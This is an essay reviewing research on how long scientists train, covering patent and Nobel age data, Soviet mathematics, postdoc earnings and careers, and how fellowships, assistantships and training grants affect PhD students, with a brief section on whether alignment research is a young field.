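In *Age and Great Invention* (2008), Jones treats the length of training as a choice between learning more and starting sooner. Suppose a student begins training at 22 and will do research until she is 65. If she trains for six years, she has 37 years left for research. A seventh year of training uses up one of them, so it is worthwhile only if it raises her output in each of the other 36 by more than 1/36, or about 3%. If she would have done her best work while young, the extra year has to raise her later output by more.

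New discoveries can make an extra year of training worthwhile. Suppose researchers had to understand A, B and C to work on problem D. Once someone solves D, the next generation may also have to understand D before working on the next problem. A student who stops at C saves a year but can contribute little afterwards.

In Jones's full model, people also choose their field. A field with little to learn attracts newcomers, who increasingly duplicate each other's work until the field is no more rewarding than any other. The model therefore predicts that people of the same generation train for equally long in every field, but specialise more and work in larger teams where there is more to learn. Over time, training lengthens in every field. Training times are exactly equal across fields because of the mathematical form Jones chose, in which researchers always spend the same share of their lifetime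 income on education.

### Evidence from inventors

Jones tested these predictions on 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999.

| Measure | Change over time | Differences between fields |
|---|---|---|
| Inventors per patent | Rose from 1.73 to 2.33 | 1.41 for amusement devices, 2.91 for drugs |
| Age at first patent | Rose by 0.66 years per decade | About 29 in 31 of 36 fields |
| Chance that a solo inventor's next patent was in a different field | Fell by about 3 percentage points per decade, from an average of 54% | Lower where patents built on more earlier patents |

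Larger teams alone would be weak evidence, since cheaper communication or more expensive equipment could also explain them. Later starts combined with narrower expertise are more persuasive, because people who studied for longer should have become broader if the amount to learn had stayed the same. In the equation, *D* equals *E*/*b*, so if *E* rises while *b* falls, *D* must have risen.

The age data are the weakest part of Jones's evidence. Patents don't list birth dates, so he looked inventors up on a website built from public records and found ages for only about 7.5% of American inventors. He could search only for people who had listed a zip code, which inventors did when they had not yet signed over the patent rights to another owner, usually a company.

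Jones also had to limit the ages he studied, because someone whose first patent in the data came at 50 might have had one before 1975. He compared fields using people whose first patent came between the ages of 23 and 33. An average taken from such a narrow range can't vary much, so the similarity between fields is weaker evidence than it seems. He found the same similarity in other age ranges, but they were narrow too.

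### The age of great discoveries

Nobel Prize winners also do their prizewinning work later than they used to. Before 1905, about two-thirds of the winners in physics, chemistry and medicine had done it before they were 40, and about a fifth before they were 30, according to the Kellogg School of Management's *Scientific productivity increases with age* (2011). By 2000, almost none had done it before 30. Jones found that the average age at the great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century in a sample that also included economics laureates and 286 notable inventors.

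Some of that rise would have happened even if individual careers had stayed the same. As the population ages, older researchers make up a larger share of the field, so they make more of the discoveries. Jones used US census data to separate this effect from changes in when people did their best work. He estimated that American innovators became active at about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. Those who started later did not make up for it by producing more at older ages.

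Longer formal education accounts for part of this delay. Laureates' age at their highest degree rose by about four years over the century, roughly half the rise in the estimated age at which their careers began. Postdocs, waiting for jobs or learning outside a degree could account for the rest.

Jones also studied laureates who were between their undergraduate and graduate degrees when a world war broke out. They finished their PhDs about two years later than others, which he takes as evidence that they had to make up the training they had missed. But a war would cause the same delay if the PhD taught nothing useful and universities and employers simply required it. People who lived through a war between 20 and 25 were also less likely to make a great discovery between 25 and 30, when the war was over. This is stronger evidence, though it could also reflect the time it took to get back into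 a laboratory.

If these estimates are right, the late start cut the innovative potential of a whole career by about 30% over the century, other things being equal, according to Jones's calculation. The loss would be larger if people are most inventive when young. Ohio State University's *Scientists hit their creative peak early in their careers* describes a study in which scientists became less innovative as their careers went on, a decline that other studies missed because less innovative people drop out. However, Clancy explains that the researchers measured time since a scientist's first publication instead of age, so someone who starts at 31 might be as innovative early in their career as someone who starts at 23.

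### The opening of Soviet mathematics

The collapse of the Soviet Union offers a rough test of whether new knowledge causes specialisation and teamwork, because it suddenly added much more knowledge to some fields of mathematics than to others. Soviet mathematicians had been among the best in the world, but their government restricted travel and foreign publication, and few outsiders read Russian. After 1990 their results spread quickly. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

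*Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) compares the three areas of theoretical mathematics in which the Soviets had been strongest relative to Americans with the three in which they had been weakest. It leaves out every paper with a Soviet author so that new collaborations with Soviet mathematicians could not affect the result.

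| | Authors per paper, 20 years before 1990 | Authors per paper, 20 years after | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-strong areas | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-weak areas | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Dividing 1.33 by 1.23 gives 1.08, so teams grew about 8% more in the Soviet-strong areas. The full estimate, which adjusts for the year and for lasting differences between areas, is also about 8%. Authors in the Soviet-strong areas cited more Soviet work after 1990 and became more specialised. The number of topics that junior authors in these areas covered in their first five years fell by about 6% relative to the Soviet-weak areas.

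The gap in team size had been stable before 1990, which makes it less likely that the Soviet-strong areas were already following a different trend. But the change in the gap took about eight years to become statistically clear, and the result rests on only six areas. When Agrawal and colleagues instead ranked all 33 areas by Soviet strength, they found no clear relationship worldwide, but did find one in Japanese journals. The study also did not measure how long anyone trained, so it supports the part of Jones's theory about specialisation and teamwork, but not directly the part about later starts.

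### Waiting for a job

The Soviet opening also brought new competitors. Borjas and Doran (2012) found that American mathematicians whose work overlapped with Soviet research became less productive after the newcomers arrived, and more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing. The newcomers' work made up for the lost American output, but there was no evidence that it greatly increased the total amount of mathematics. One would expect this if universities had a roughly fixed number of jobs and journals had a fixed number of pages.

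Tougher competition could also explain larger teams, since a mathematician who needs more papers to get a job may join more projects. Japanese journals help test this explanation because Japan received Soviet ideas but few Soviet mathematicians. Teams there still grew about 7% more in the areas where Soviet mathematics was strong. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), also reports that the effect was unrelated to how many Soviet scholars lived in a country. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out competition entirely, because mathematicians compete for jobs across borders.

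Scarce permanent posts are an obvious reason for late starts in the life sciences, and the next section examines how long postdocs wait and why. We can't tell from the rising age at first R01 grant whether scientists are still learning or are waiting for a post, because they usually need a suitable university post to apply. Patents are more informative because nobody needs a professorship to file one. Inventors also started later, which is some evidence for the burden of knowledge.

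Specialisation distinguishes the two explanations less well than Jones suggests. A postdoc competing for a scarce job may keep to one topic because she can publish on it quickly, and the biomedical researchers who stayed close to their advisor's topic did better early in their careers. A shortage of jobs could therefore make people train longer and specialise more, even if the amount they had to learn stayed the same.

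A sudden increase in permanent jobs, with no change in what scientists need to know, would distinguish better between the explanations. For example, a government might double the number of junior professorships in biology, allowing departments that had been hiring people at 38 to hire them at 33. The younger recruits would do as well as earlier ones if those five years had only been a wait for a job, but worse if scientists had needed the time to learn. The comparison would have to account for departments hiring weaker candidates when they have more jobs to fill.

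Without such an event, researchers could compare the age at which scientists first carry out a good project of their own design with the age at which they get a permanent job. If both ages rise together, learning is the more likely cause. If only the age at which they get a permanent job rises, scientists are probably ready for independent work but waiting for a position. This test could mislead where PIs choose all the projects, because a capable postdoc has no chance to show that she could design one.

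### Young physicists and quantum mechanics

In physics, the ages at which future laureates finished their PhDs and did their prizewinning work fell in the early twentieth century, reached a low in the late 1920s and then rose again. Chemistry and medicine had no such dip. Paul Dirac, who wrote a verse claiming that a physicist was better dead than alive after 30, made a major contribution to quantum mechanics at 26.

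Between 1900 and 1927, physicists found that their existing theories failed on a small set of new puzzles, and they built quantum mechanics to replace them. A student no longer had to master as much of the old physics to reach the frontier, and an older physicist's knowledge of it was worth less. In the equation, *D* fell. Jones suggests that a future revolution could reduce the burden again, as could better ways of teaching. (A later section discusses AI tools that might shorten or replace some of the learning.)

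A change in the type of work may also have helped younger scientists. *Age dynamics in scientific creativity* (Jones and Weinberg, 2011) found that changes in the age of laureates within a field closely tracked changes in training and in the share of theoretical contributions. If theorists tend to do their best work earlier than experimenters, a shift toward theory would lower the average age even if students had just as much to learn.

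Young people may also do well in a new field because it has few older people to direct them. The University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* reports that as the average age in a field rises, its ideas age even faster, and young people come under pressure to adopt older ideas.

The physics case doesn't fit Jones's full model very well. In the model, when a field becomes easier to enter, many students move into it. They still train for as long as students in other fields, but they learn more of the field. In physics, though, training became shorter. Perhaps students did not move between fields quickly enough, or perhaps future laureates cared more about starting on the new problems than about income, which guides choices in the model.

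### Whether alignment is a young field

Alignment research, the part of AI safety that tries to keep AI systems pursuing their intended goals, might let students contribute early for the same reasons. Much of it concerns large language models, which are only a few years old. A student studying why a model gives answers it has the information to reject won't find decades of theory on it. Her supervisor may have started working on the question only a year or two before she did.

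On the other hand, alignment students may still have to learn machine learning first. The student in the first section who tested a method for spotting false answers needed programming, statistics and knowledge of how to train and evaluate models, none of which is specific to alignment. If machine learning takes four years to learn and the alignment literature takes six months, she needs four and a half years, however new her question is. More theoretical work may need less engineering but more mathematics.

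The authors' ages would not show how heavy the burden is. A field that has recently grown fast will have many young authors whether its burden is high or low, just as an ageing population produces older laureates. A 24-year-old first author may also have several years of machine learning research behind her. A better test would record how much research in any field each first author had done before her first alignment paper, and compare people who came from machine learning with people who did not. If newcomers without that background soon did equally good work, the burden would be low. The comparison should include people who tried and published nothing.

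How much training a student needs before working independently probably depends on the task. A newcomer may notice a question that experienced researchers have overlooked, but to run an experiment that convinces them, she needs to know what machine learning researchers have learned about how results go wrong. Working with an older student who knows this would let her contribute before she has learned it all herself.

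Any advantage newcomers have may not last. In Jones's model, a field that is easy to enter becomes crowded. In physics, the age at which physicists made great achievements started to rise again once quantum mechanics was established. A student who joins alignment research in five years may have to learn much of what today's students are discovering.

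## Whether postdocs are apprentices or low-cost labour

Kahn and Ginther (2017) report in *The impact of postdoctoral training on early careers in biomedicine* that about 80% of people who earn a biomedical PhD in the United States start their careers in a postdoc. Those who do spend an average of 4.5 of their first eight years after the PhD as postdocs. US funders officially define these years as training. Ginther gave another reason for postdocs in the University of Kansas' *Study recommends changes to postdoctoral science positions* (2017), where she said that biomedical scientists "require postdocs in order to do the work of science".

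If postdocs are apprentices, they accept low pay for a few years because the skills they learn will raise what they produce or earn later. If they are low-cost labour, PIs get skilled work at a discount, and the postdocs' later careers go no better than if they had taken another job. In that case, the number of postdocs should also track PIs' budgets more closely than how much new PhDs still have to learn.

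A postdoc can be both an apprentice and low-cost labour. Pay and research output can also move in opposite directions, because a skill may be worth a great deal to science and little to a drug company. Training that lowers a postdoc's lifetime earnings might still be a good investment for a funder who cares about *L*, the later research that the training makes possible.

### What a postdoc does to later pay

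Kahn and Ginther used US government surveys to follow 10,402 people who earned biomedical PhDs between 1980 and 2010. In the first four years after the PhD, postdocs had a median starting salary of $44,724 in 2013 dollars, compared with $73,662 for people who went straight into other jobs.

Both views predict that pay gap, because apprentices earn little too. But if the training paid off in the job market, former postdocs should eventually earn more than people who skipped it. In the first 15 years, they only caught up. Ten years after the PhD, they still earned about $12,000 a year less than otherwise similar people who had never been postdocs. Over 15 years, former postdocs in industry earned about $240,000 (21%) less in total.

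Kahn and Ginther adjusted for several signs of ability and found that people from higher-ranked departments and people who finished the PhD faster were more likely to take a postdoc. This makes it less likely that postdocs earn less because they were weaker scientists to begin with, and the true loss could be larger than the estimate. However, companies may pay for abilities that a department's rank doesn't reflect. Someone who is good at managing people might skip the postdoc and earn more because of that skill.

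Kahn and Ginther reply that if postdocs' strengths were academic, former postdocs should at least earn more in university research jobs outside the tenure track (the route to a permanent professorship), but they found that former postdocs earned less there too. *Task Mismatch and Salary Penalties* (Diethorn and Marschke, 2023) used the same surveys and found that former postdocs earned 16% more in these jobs. The results differ because Kahn and Ginther classified people by the job they held ten years after the PhD, while Diethorn and Marschke used the job they held in each year. The second method seems better because many people move in and out of this kind of work.

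Diethorn and Marschke found a 16% pay penalty for former postdocs in industry, and they think a mismatch in tasks explains it. In surveys that asked people which tasks they spent their time on, three-quarters of postdocs mainly did basic research, but only 10% of former postdocs in industry did. Industry jobs more often involved managing projects, developing products or doing applied research. People earned more when their later tasks better matched what they had done in the years after the PhD, and this match explained most of the variation between sectors.

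On this account, postdocs learn real but narrow skills. A scientist might spend four years studying how one protein folds, then join a drug company to run a project with a budget and a deadline. The company pays her less than a colleague who has spent those four years running such projects because she is less practised at the job, even if she is the better scientist.

### Whether it leads to a research job

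Most postdocs say they want a tenure-track research post. Only 27% of the former postdocs in Kahn and Ginther's data had one ten years after the PhD, and the figure had fallen to 21% by 2013.

Cheng (2023), in *What's another year?*, looked beyond biomedicine, at 135,599 people with US doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. She compared how many moved to a tenure-track post straight from graduate school with how many did so after a postdoc:

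| Year of PhD | After a postdoc | Straight from graduate school |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1980 | 40.9% | 37.2% |
| 2000–2013 | 18.4% | 21.8% |

Among those who graduated between 2010 and 2013, both figures were below 20%. Cheng concludes that a postdoc no longer improves the odds of getting on the tenure track. The figures for the latest graduates are the least reliable, because her data end in 2015, when many people who finished a PhD in 2012 or 2013 would still have been postdocs.

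This seems to contradict Kahn and Ginther, who describe a postdoc as essentially necessary for a tenure-track research job. In their sample, only 17 people who earned a PhD after about 1995 had reached such a job without a postdoc, three of them at major research universities. But Kahn and Ginther counted only jobs that involved research, while Cheng counted every tenure-track post, including those at colleges where professors mostly teach. Cheng also combined biology, where most people do a postdoc, with fields such as engineering, where most people skip it.

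In Cheng's own data, 51% of the people who went from a postdoc to a tenure-track post went to a university with very high research activity, compared with 30% of those who came straight from graduate school. If those shares held for the 2000–2013 graduates, about 9% of postdocs and 6% of the others would have reached a tenure-track post at such a university. Former postdocs were also far more likely to take university jobs outside the tenure track (24% against 9%). A postdoc therefore seems to keep people in research-intensive institutions, though often without a permanent post.

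Cheng had little information on individual ability, and she thinks postdocs may just want academic research more than other people do. *From goal to outcome*, a study of people who earned biomedical PhDs between 1997 and 2021, helps with the question of motivation because it recorded what graduates wanted when they defended their dissertations. Among those who wanted a research career, 84% of those who did a postdoc went into research, compared with 52% of those who did not. However, a stated goal is a weak measure of how much someone wants a career, and those who skipped the postdoc may have been less determined or have had fewer offers.

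Diethorn and Marschke estimate that a postdoc raises the chance of a tenure-track research job in biomedicine by 21 percentage points. The estimate held up when they assumed that the differences they couldn't measure resembled the ones they could. They ask whether such a postdoc is an apprenticeship or a lottery ticket, which is a fair question because the training mainly benefits the minority who get these jobs.

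Suppose that a graduate could go straight into industry, that a postdoc would cost her $240,000 in lost earnings whether or not she became a professor, and that it would raise her chance of becoming one by 21 percentage points. If she wanted nothing else from the postdoc, it would be worthwhile only if she valued the professorship at about $1.1 million more than the industry job ($240,000 ÷ 0.21). Some people do value academic research that much, but others would probably decline a postdoc if they saw even these rough figures beforehand.

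### Why postdocs wait

Postdocs last no longer than they used to, although one might expect them to have lengthened if the growing burden of knowledge explained why people do them. Cheng found that time in graduate school rose from an average of 5.8 years for people who finished between 1960 and 1980 to 8.0 years for those who finished between 2000 and 2013. The share who then became postdocs rose from 29% to 40%, but the time they spent as postdocs has averaged about 2.7 years since 1970, with no significant change. Kahn and Ginther found no long-term rise in biomedicine either, although postdocs there last longer. If scientists have more to learn than before, they seem to learn it during the PhD.

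Permanent posts are scarce. Between 1981 and 2013, US universities added about 8,700 tenured and tenure-track jobs in biomedicine, while the number of US-trained PhDs rose by about 102,000. A scientist who wants one of these jobs has good reason to wait as a postdoc rather than in industry. Cheng found that most people in permanent jobs never switch to another type of job, so someone who leaves academic research is unlikely to return. A postdoc keeps the option open, but each year spent waiting lowers average earnings over a 30-year career by about $3,700 a year.

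PIs' budgets also influence how many people become postdocs. The NIH's budget doubled between 1998 and 2003. The share of new biomedical PhDs who became postdocs peaked at 90% for those who graduated in 2003, then fell to 74% for the class of 2008. Meanwhile, applications for the NIH's own postdoctoral fellowships dropped from about 2,100 in 1998 to about 1,500 in 2002. Heggeness, Ginther and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, think applications fell because PIs had more money to hire postdocs, who then did not need to write their own proposals. Graduates in 2003 are unlikely to have needed more training than graduates in 2008, so these swings fit the labour view better. But 74% is still a large share, and PIs' budgets alone may not explain why postdocs are so common.

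### What a fellowship adds

The most encouraging evidence about postdocs comes from applicants for NIH postdoctoral fellowships. Applicants propose a project to carry out under a mentor, and reviewers score the proposal. Heggeness and colleagues compared 9,276 people who won a fellowship between 1996 and 2008 with 5,000 unsuccessful applicants. Of the winners, 20.4% later won an R01 grant from the NIH, compared with 12.2% of the others.

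To separate the fellowship's effect from the winners' greater promise, Heggeness and colleagues matched winners with unsuccessful applicants who had similar scores and, in some versions, had applied to the same NIH institute in the same round. Matching reduced the gap from 8.2 percentage points to between 2.6 and 4.6, so selection accounts for roughly half of the original gap or more. The fellowship also raised the chance of winning any later NIH research grant by 4.0 to 6.3 percentage points. In the least favourable version, the effects on both outcomes could have been due to chance.

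People often quote figures of 4.6 to 6.1 points for an R01 and 6.3 to 8.2 points for any later award. These come from a 2018 draft of the study, which NBER Digest's *Postdoctoral Fellowships and Career Choice in Science* (2018) summarised, and are higher than the published figures.

These numbers mostly compare postdocs who had a fellowship with postdocs who didn't, because most unsuccessful applicants probably did a postdoc anyway. They typically looked for a place on a PI's grant or applied elsewhere. The numbers therefore don't measure the effect of doing a postdoc, and they can show a benefit from the fellowship even if Kahn and Ginther are right that the average postdoc loses money.

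Jacob and Lefgren (2011), in *The impact of NIH postdoctoral training grants on scientific productivity*, studied everyone who applied for NIH postdoctoral fellowships between 1980 and 2000. They used a regression discontinuity, which compares applicants just above and just below the funding cutoff. If the NIH can fund four of ten applicants, the fourth and fifth probably have almost the same score and similar promise, but only the fourth gets the money. Jacob and Lefgren estimated that a fellowship led to about one more publication over the next five years, an increase of 20%.

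Heggeness and colleagues object that there was often no real cutoff. NIH staff could pass over an applicant with a good score for one whose project suited their institute better, and about one decision in eight did not follow the order of the scores. They argue that this rules out Jacob and Lefgren's method and that matching is safer. But staff who fund the fifth applicant instead of the fourth usually saw something they liked in the application. If whatever they saw also predicts success, matching applicants on scores will miss it too.

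The effect of one paper, which may seem small for a competitive award, is similar to the gain Jacob and Lefgren found from the NIH's larger research grants. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, they suggest that scientists who are denied a grant often find other money. Postdocs could do the same. An unsuccessful applicant who joins a PI's project still does research, so comparing unsuccessful applicants with award winners understates what two years of funded work produce.

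It is less clear how the fellowship helps. Winners may have more freedom to pursue their own project, or the award may impress the people who judge their later applications. Either seems more likely than Heggeness and colleagues' suggestion that applicants learn from planning a project and writing a proposal, since the unsuccessful applicants had done that too. Winning also reduced the share who never applied for another NIH research grant by 7 to 10 percentage points, so it seems to have kept some people from giving up.

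A two-year fellowship at about $60,000 a year costs the NIH about $120,000. Dividing that by the increase of 2.6 to 4.6 percentage points in the chance of winning an R01 gives $2.6 million to $4.6 million for each additional R01 winner. This overstates the cost, because the fellows also do two years of research and the NIH would have paid for some of them through a PI's grant anyway.

Evidence on which postdocs succeed is harder to interpret. *Rethinking postdoc careers through the science of science* (Youyou and Feng, 2025) describes a study by Duan and colleagues of about 45,000 careers. Publishing a high-impact paper as a postdoc was associated with a rise in the chance of a faculty job from below 60% to above 65%. This held even for people who had published a strong paper during the PhD, which makes it less likely that the association only reflects that these people were better researchers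 to begin with. It doesn't rule that out, and a postdoc may also publish such a paper because she joined a well-run lab.

The study also compares postdocs only with one another, so it can't show whether they would have done better without a postdoc. Its sample, drawn from a professional networking site, seems unusually successful. Nearly 60% of those without a high-impact paper became faculty, while only about a fifth of recent postdocs in the US surveys reached the tenure track. Differences in field and in the definition of a faculty job may explain part of this gap. Postdocs who moderately changed topic after the PhD had more early success than those who kept the same topic, which is some evidence that a second lab is useful when it offers something new to learn.

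### Grants that buy work from trainees

Even a conscientious PI can have trouble putting a postdoc's training first. In *Jonathan Yewdell Discusses Viral Immunology, Vaccine Development, Navigating a Scientific Career* (Greenspan, 2024), Yewdell, an immunologist who runs a lab at the NIH, says that science made a mistake by "confusing our training pool with our labor pool". In his view, a grant is a contract for work, and the students and postdocs who do it are subcontractors. The PI has to deliver the work to keep the lab going and often to earn a salary, but that work only partly overlaps with what the trainees need. Yewdell calls this a major conflict of interest and thinks a government that wants the work done should pay professionals to do it.

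A PI could reply that people learn research by doing it, and that a grant pays for the demanding work that teaches them. Yewdell would accept part of this, since he advises young scientists to do as many experiments as possible. But he says that designing and interpreting the experiments is what matters for training, whether or not a paper results, and that students learn more when some of them fail. He describes his own undergraduate project as useless except as training, and a PI could not use a project like that to justify renewing a grant.

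The reply is strongest at the beginning of a postdoc. Suppose a biologist joins a lab to learn how to grow a delicate type of nerve cell. She kills most of her cells for six months, works out why, and becomes the only person in the building who can grow them reliably. Over the next two years, she grows cells for four papers and is an author on all of them. The work is still skilled and her CV keeps improving, but she did most of her learning in the first six months. The PI gained little from her then, but now depends on her and doesn't want to lose her.

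The PI therefore becomes more interested in keeping her just as her training runs out. A third-year student doing routine work is in a similar position, but she leaves when she finishes her dissertation, whereas a postdoc has no equivalent endpoint. In 1998 the Association of American Universities recommended limiting postdocs to six years, and 70% of its members had done so by 2005, according to Kahn and Ginther. Such a limit prevents the longest postdocs, but it would not have helped the biologist, who had learned to grow the cells long before reaching it.

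### When a postdoc should be a staff job

Postdocs still earn much less than they could elsewhere. Youyou and Feng give the NIH's minimum postdoc salary as $61,008. Lo, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the associations between mental health, life balance, work-method autonomy*, put the median salary for US research scientists with similar training at $136,000, more than twice as much. They also cite an average postdoc working week of 53 hours, which makes the minimum salary about $22 an hour.

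The gap is probably larger in machine learning, where technology companies compete for the same people. That would help explain why computer science has so few postdocs. Their scarcity makes the biomedical results a poor guide to that field. Kahn and Ginther left out subjects in which postdocs are uncommon, because people there tend to take one when they are unhappy with their job offers. Former postdocs in such a field might therefore do worse than their classmates even if the training was excellent. But a machine learning researcher who turns down a high salary for a postdoc may be unusually committed to a question, which would bias the comparison the other way.

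Low pay is easier to defend if the postdoc gets training in return. Suppose a staff scientist would cost $100,000 a year to do the work a postdoc does for $61,000. The postdoc is in effect paying $39,000 a year for training, much as a student pays tuition. That might be a good price in a year when she learns a new method and plans her first independent project. It is a bad price in a year when she repeats what she can already do, though the PI still saves $39,000.

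It is hard to tell from the job title whether a postdoc's year is training or low-cost labour. A funder or an applicant could ask the PI what the postdoc will be able to do in two years that she can't do now, and who will teach her. Someone preparing to run a lab needs practice in choosing questions and a project she can take with her when she leaves. If the PI has already chosen the question and the methods, and mainly needs someone reliable to carry out the plan, the lab needs a staff scientist. Former lab members are a good check on the PI's answers. Yewdell gives people who want to join his lab the email address of everyone who has worked there.

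According to Chemistry World, Kahn and Ginther recommend hiring more staff scientists in place of postdocs, raising postdoc pay and limiting how long a postdoc can last. Hiring staff scientists would also keep a lab from losing its most skilled people every few years. But at the salaries in the example, $500,000 pays for eight postdocs or five staff scientists, so a PI who switched would publish fewer papers unless each staff scientist produced more than a postdoc. Kahn and Ginther acknowledge that nobody knows whether the present system produces more or better science than one in which more PhDs went straight into jobs.

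The effect on *L* depends on who would have filled the postdoc places. If most of them would have left research after five years anyway, then with fewer places science would lose little of their later work, and they could start other careers sooner. But a lab that hired only staff would also turn away the few who would have gone on to run their own labs, and it can't reliably identify them in advance.

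## What fellowships, assistantships and training grants each do

A PI who pays a student from a project grant can decide what the student works on, because the grant pays for that work. If the student wins a fellowship, the PI no longer has that control, but also loses less if the student never learns to do the work well. A fellowship could therefore help or harm the student's training, and the main studies' findings seem to conflict on which happens.

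### Who chooses, and who loses if a project fails

With a research assistantship, the PI chooses both the student and the project, and has usually set the research question in the grant application before the student arrives. Kinoshita, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating systematic differences in no job offers for STEM doctoral recipients*, point out that an assistant's work adds directly to the PI's output, which gives the PI a reason to train and manage the student. If the project fails, the PI has less to show when the grant comes up for renewal, so the PI will often help to rescue it or move the student to one that is going better.

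With a fellowship, the funder's reviewers choose the student and she chooses the project, at least in principle. In a lab science she still needs equipment and someone who knows how to use it, so a PI has to agree to host her. Reviewers may also partly be choosing the host. Schaller found that universities received more F31s, the NIH's fellowships for individual doctoral students, if they had larger programmes and more R01 money. The number of F31s was unrelated to how productive a university's doctoral students were. If a fellow's project fails, the funder loses its money, and the PI loses some time and perhaps a co-authored paper.

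The faculty who run a training grant programme choose its trainees, often before the trainees have a lab. Each trainee then agrees on a project within the programme's theme with a PI, who supervises her. The programme adds courses and some oversight. One failed project does the programme little harm, but it could have trouble renewing the grant if many of its trainees did badly. The grant often pays a trainee for only part of the PhD, as it does for Oregon's neuroscience students, so by the time it ends a PI has to want her enough to take over paying her.

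| | Research assistantship | Fellowship | Training grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the student | The PI | The funder's reviewers | The programme's faculty |
| Who chooses the project | The PI | The student, if a PI will host it | The student and the PI, within the programme's theme |
| Who supervises | A PI who needs the results | A PI who may not need them | A PI, with some oversight from the programme |
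| Who loses if the project fails, besides the student | The PI | The funder | The funder, and the programme if it happens often |

Few faculty at UW-Madison supported moving students from project grants to training grants, according to *Strategies from UW-Madison for rescuing biomedical research in the US*. They objected that training grants cover only part of the cost, support few foreign students and are too narrow in focus. They would also have lost control of the money, which may have influenced their view.

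Many students are paid in more than one of these ways during a PhD. Researchers usually classify students by their main source of support, so a student classified as a fellow may have spent two years as an assistant.

### Winners and runners-up

The National Science Foundation (NSF) awards its Graduate Research Fellowships to students at the start of graduate school. In 2021 each fellowship paid the student a $34,000 stipend and the university $12,000 a year for three years, a total of $138,000. Applicants submit a short research plan, a personal statement, references and transcripts. The NSF publishes the names of the runners-up, who receive an honourable mention but no money and mostly work as research or teaching assistants.

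Graddy-Reed, Lanahan and D’Agostino (2021), in *Training across the academy*, compared 1,836 award winners with 1,842 runners-up from 1995 to 2005. They first matched students on sex, subject and university, then again on traits such as whether they had already published. They followed both groups for ten years after the award.

| Outcome | Winners | Runners-up | Estimated effect of the award |
|---|---|---|---|
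| Completed the PhD | 87% | 82% | +2.5 percentage points |
| First job was a postdoc | 47% | 41% | +5.7 points |
| First job was in academic research | 54% | 48% | +4.3 points |
| First job was on the tenure track | 11% | 11% | No clear effect |
| First job was in research of any kind | 86% | 87% | No clear effect |

The last row matters most to a funder who cares about *L* and doesn't mind where the research happens. The fellowship moved people towards universities but did not raise the share of graduates who went into research. The extra postdocs are also a doubtful benefit, given how biomedical postdocs tend to fare later. The gain in completion is easier to value, though it was only about one additional PhD for every 40 fellowships.

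Winners also published more, averaging 5.9 articles by the tenth year compared with 4.6 for the runners-up. The adjusted estimate of the gap is smaller, at about 0.6 articles, partly because it averages over the whole decade and the gap took about three years to appear. Winners' papers received about 4.5 more citations each, on an average of 32.

Graddy-Reed and colleagues found a similar effect in a 2018 study of life scientists, where the fellowship added about two-thirds of a paper over ten years. At the award's 2021 value, that would be roughly $207,000 per additional paper. The fellowships in the study were presumably cheaper, but the larger problem with this figure is that the runners-up were paid too, so a fellowship may also have freed a PI's money for another student.

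In the life sciences, most of the gain came from students who had not published before they applied. This fits the later study, in which the fellowship did not raise the number of papers among the top tenth of publishers. But that comparison is weak evidence because it defines top publishers partly by what they wrote after the award. If the fellowship lifts an average student into the top tenth, she is compared with other top publishers, and the comparison understates the fellowship's effect.

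A 2019 study by the same group found that the fellowship raised men's output but found no evidence that it raised women's. Graddy-Reed and Lanahan (2018), in *Funding for the Future*, describe the effect for women in the life sciences as near zero. Fellows without an assigned project may depend more on being invited to join other people's projects, and women may be invited less often, but this is only a guess.

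Selection could explain some of the winners' advantage. Reviewers preferred them to the runners-up after reading their research plans and references, which the matching did not include. The two groups had published at similar rates before the award, but this is weak evidence that they were comparable, because only about 7% had published anything. But an honourable mention may also help a career, in which case the comparison understates the benefit of winning over receiving neither the award nor a mention.

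Graddy-Reed and colleagues could not separate the effect of the money from that of the prestige. An unknown private funder can give a student the same stipend and free time, but not an award that hiring committees recognise.

### Whether fellows lose touch with their advisors

Graddy-Reed and colleagues found that winning a fellowship made a student about 4 percentage points more likely to have co-authored a paper with her advisor, but didn't change the share of her papers written with the advisor. This suggests that fellows don't drift away from their advisors, even though they don't have to deal with a PI every week as assistants do.

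They also looked at 885 students whose advisors had supervised both winners and runners-up, so that differences between advisors could not explain the result. Winners in this group were about 7 percentage points more likely to have written with their advisor, their papers were cited more, and they finished about two months sooner. An advisor might still give more time to a student who arrives with a famous award, so prestige could explain part of these differences.

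The researchers also asked students an open question about their experience of the programme. Of the 114 who answered, 63% were positive and 7% negative. One winner whose department had not supported her proposal found the fellowship isolating, but one advisor said that a fellow had provided an opportunity to "branch out my research in a new direction". A PI who has promised a funder specific results can rarely do that.

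### Assistants and research jobs

Results from biomedicine are less favourable to fellowships. An NIH task force had recommended supporting fewer students on assistantships and more on fellowships and traineeships (places on training grants). Bourne (2013), in *A fair deal for PhD students and postdocs*, likewise argued that staffing labs mainly with trainees on project grants was making both training and research unsustainable. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari (2016), in *Training the scientific workforce*, used survey data on US biomedical departments and their new PhDs to examine what such a change might do.

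Comparing fellows directly with assistants would confuse the effect of the funding with the reasons people received it, because reviewers choose fellows for their promise and strong departments win more training grants. Blume-Kohout and Adhikari therefore used instrumental variables, as other economists did to study foreign enrolment and the dismissals of 1933. Their estimates would be biased if whatever brought a department more traineeships had also paid for something else that attracted students, such as new laboratories.

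Blume-Kohout and Adhikari found that more NIH traineeships and fellowships raised a programme's total enrolment, particularly of women. *Are Graduate Students Rational?* reports, citing earlier work by the same pair, that more NIH assistantships also raise total enrolment. But graduates funded mainly as assistants were more likely than fellows to take research jobs, by 4.6 to 11 percentage points according to Kinoshita and colleagues.

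Whether that gap is a reason to avoid traineeships depends on whether they add to assistantships or replace them. Suppose a programme has 20 assistants, 70% of whom will go into research, and that 60% of trainees would do so. If the NIH adds five traineeships and enrolment rises by five, the programme produces 17 researchers instead of 14, although the share of students who go into research falls from 70% to 68%. If the NIH pays for the traineeships by cutting five assistantships, the programme produces 13.5. The task force had proposed something closer to the second change.

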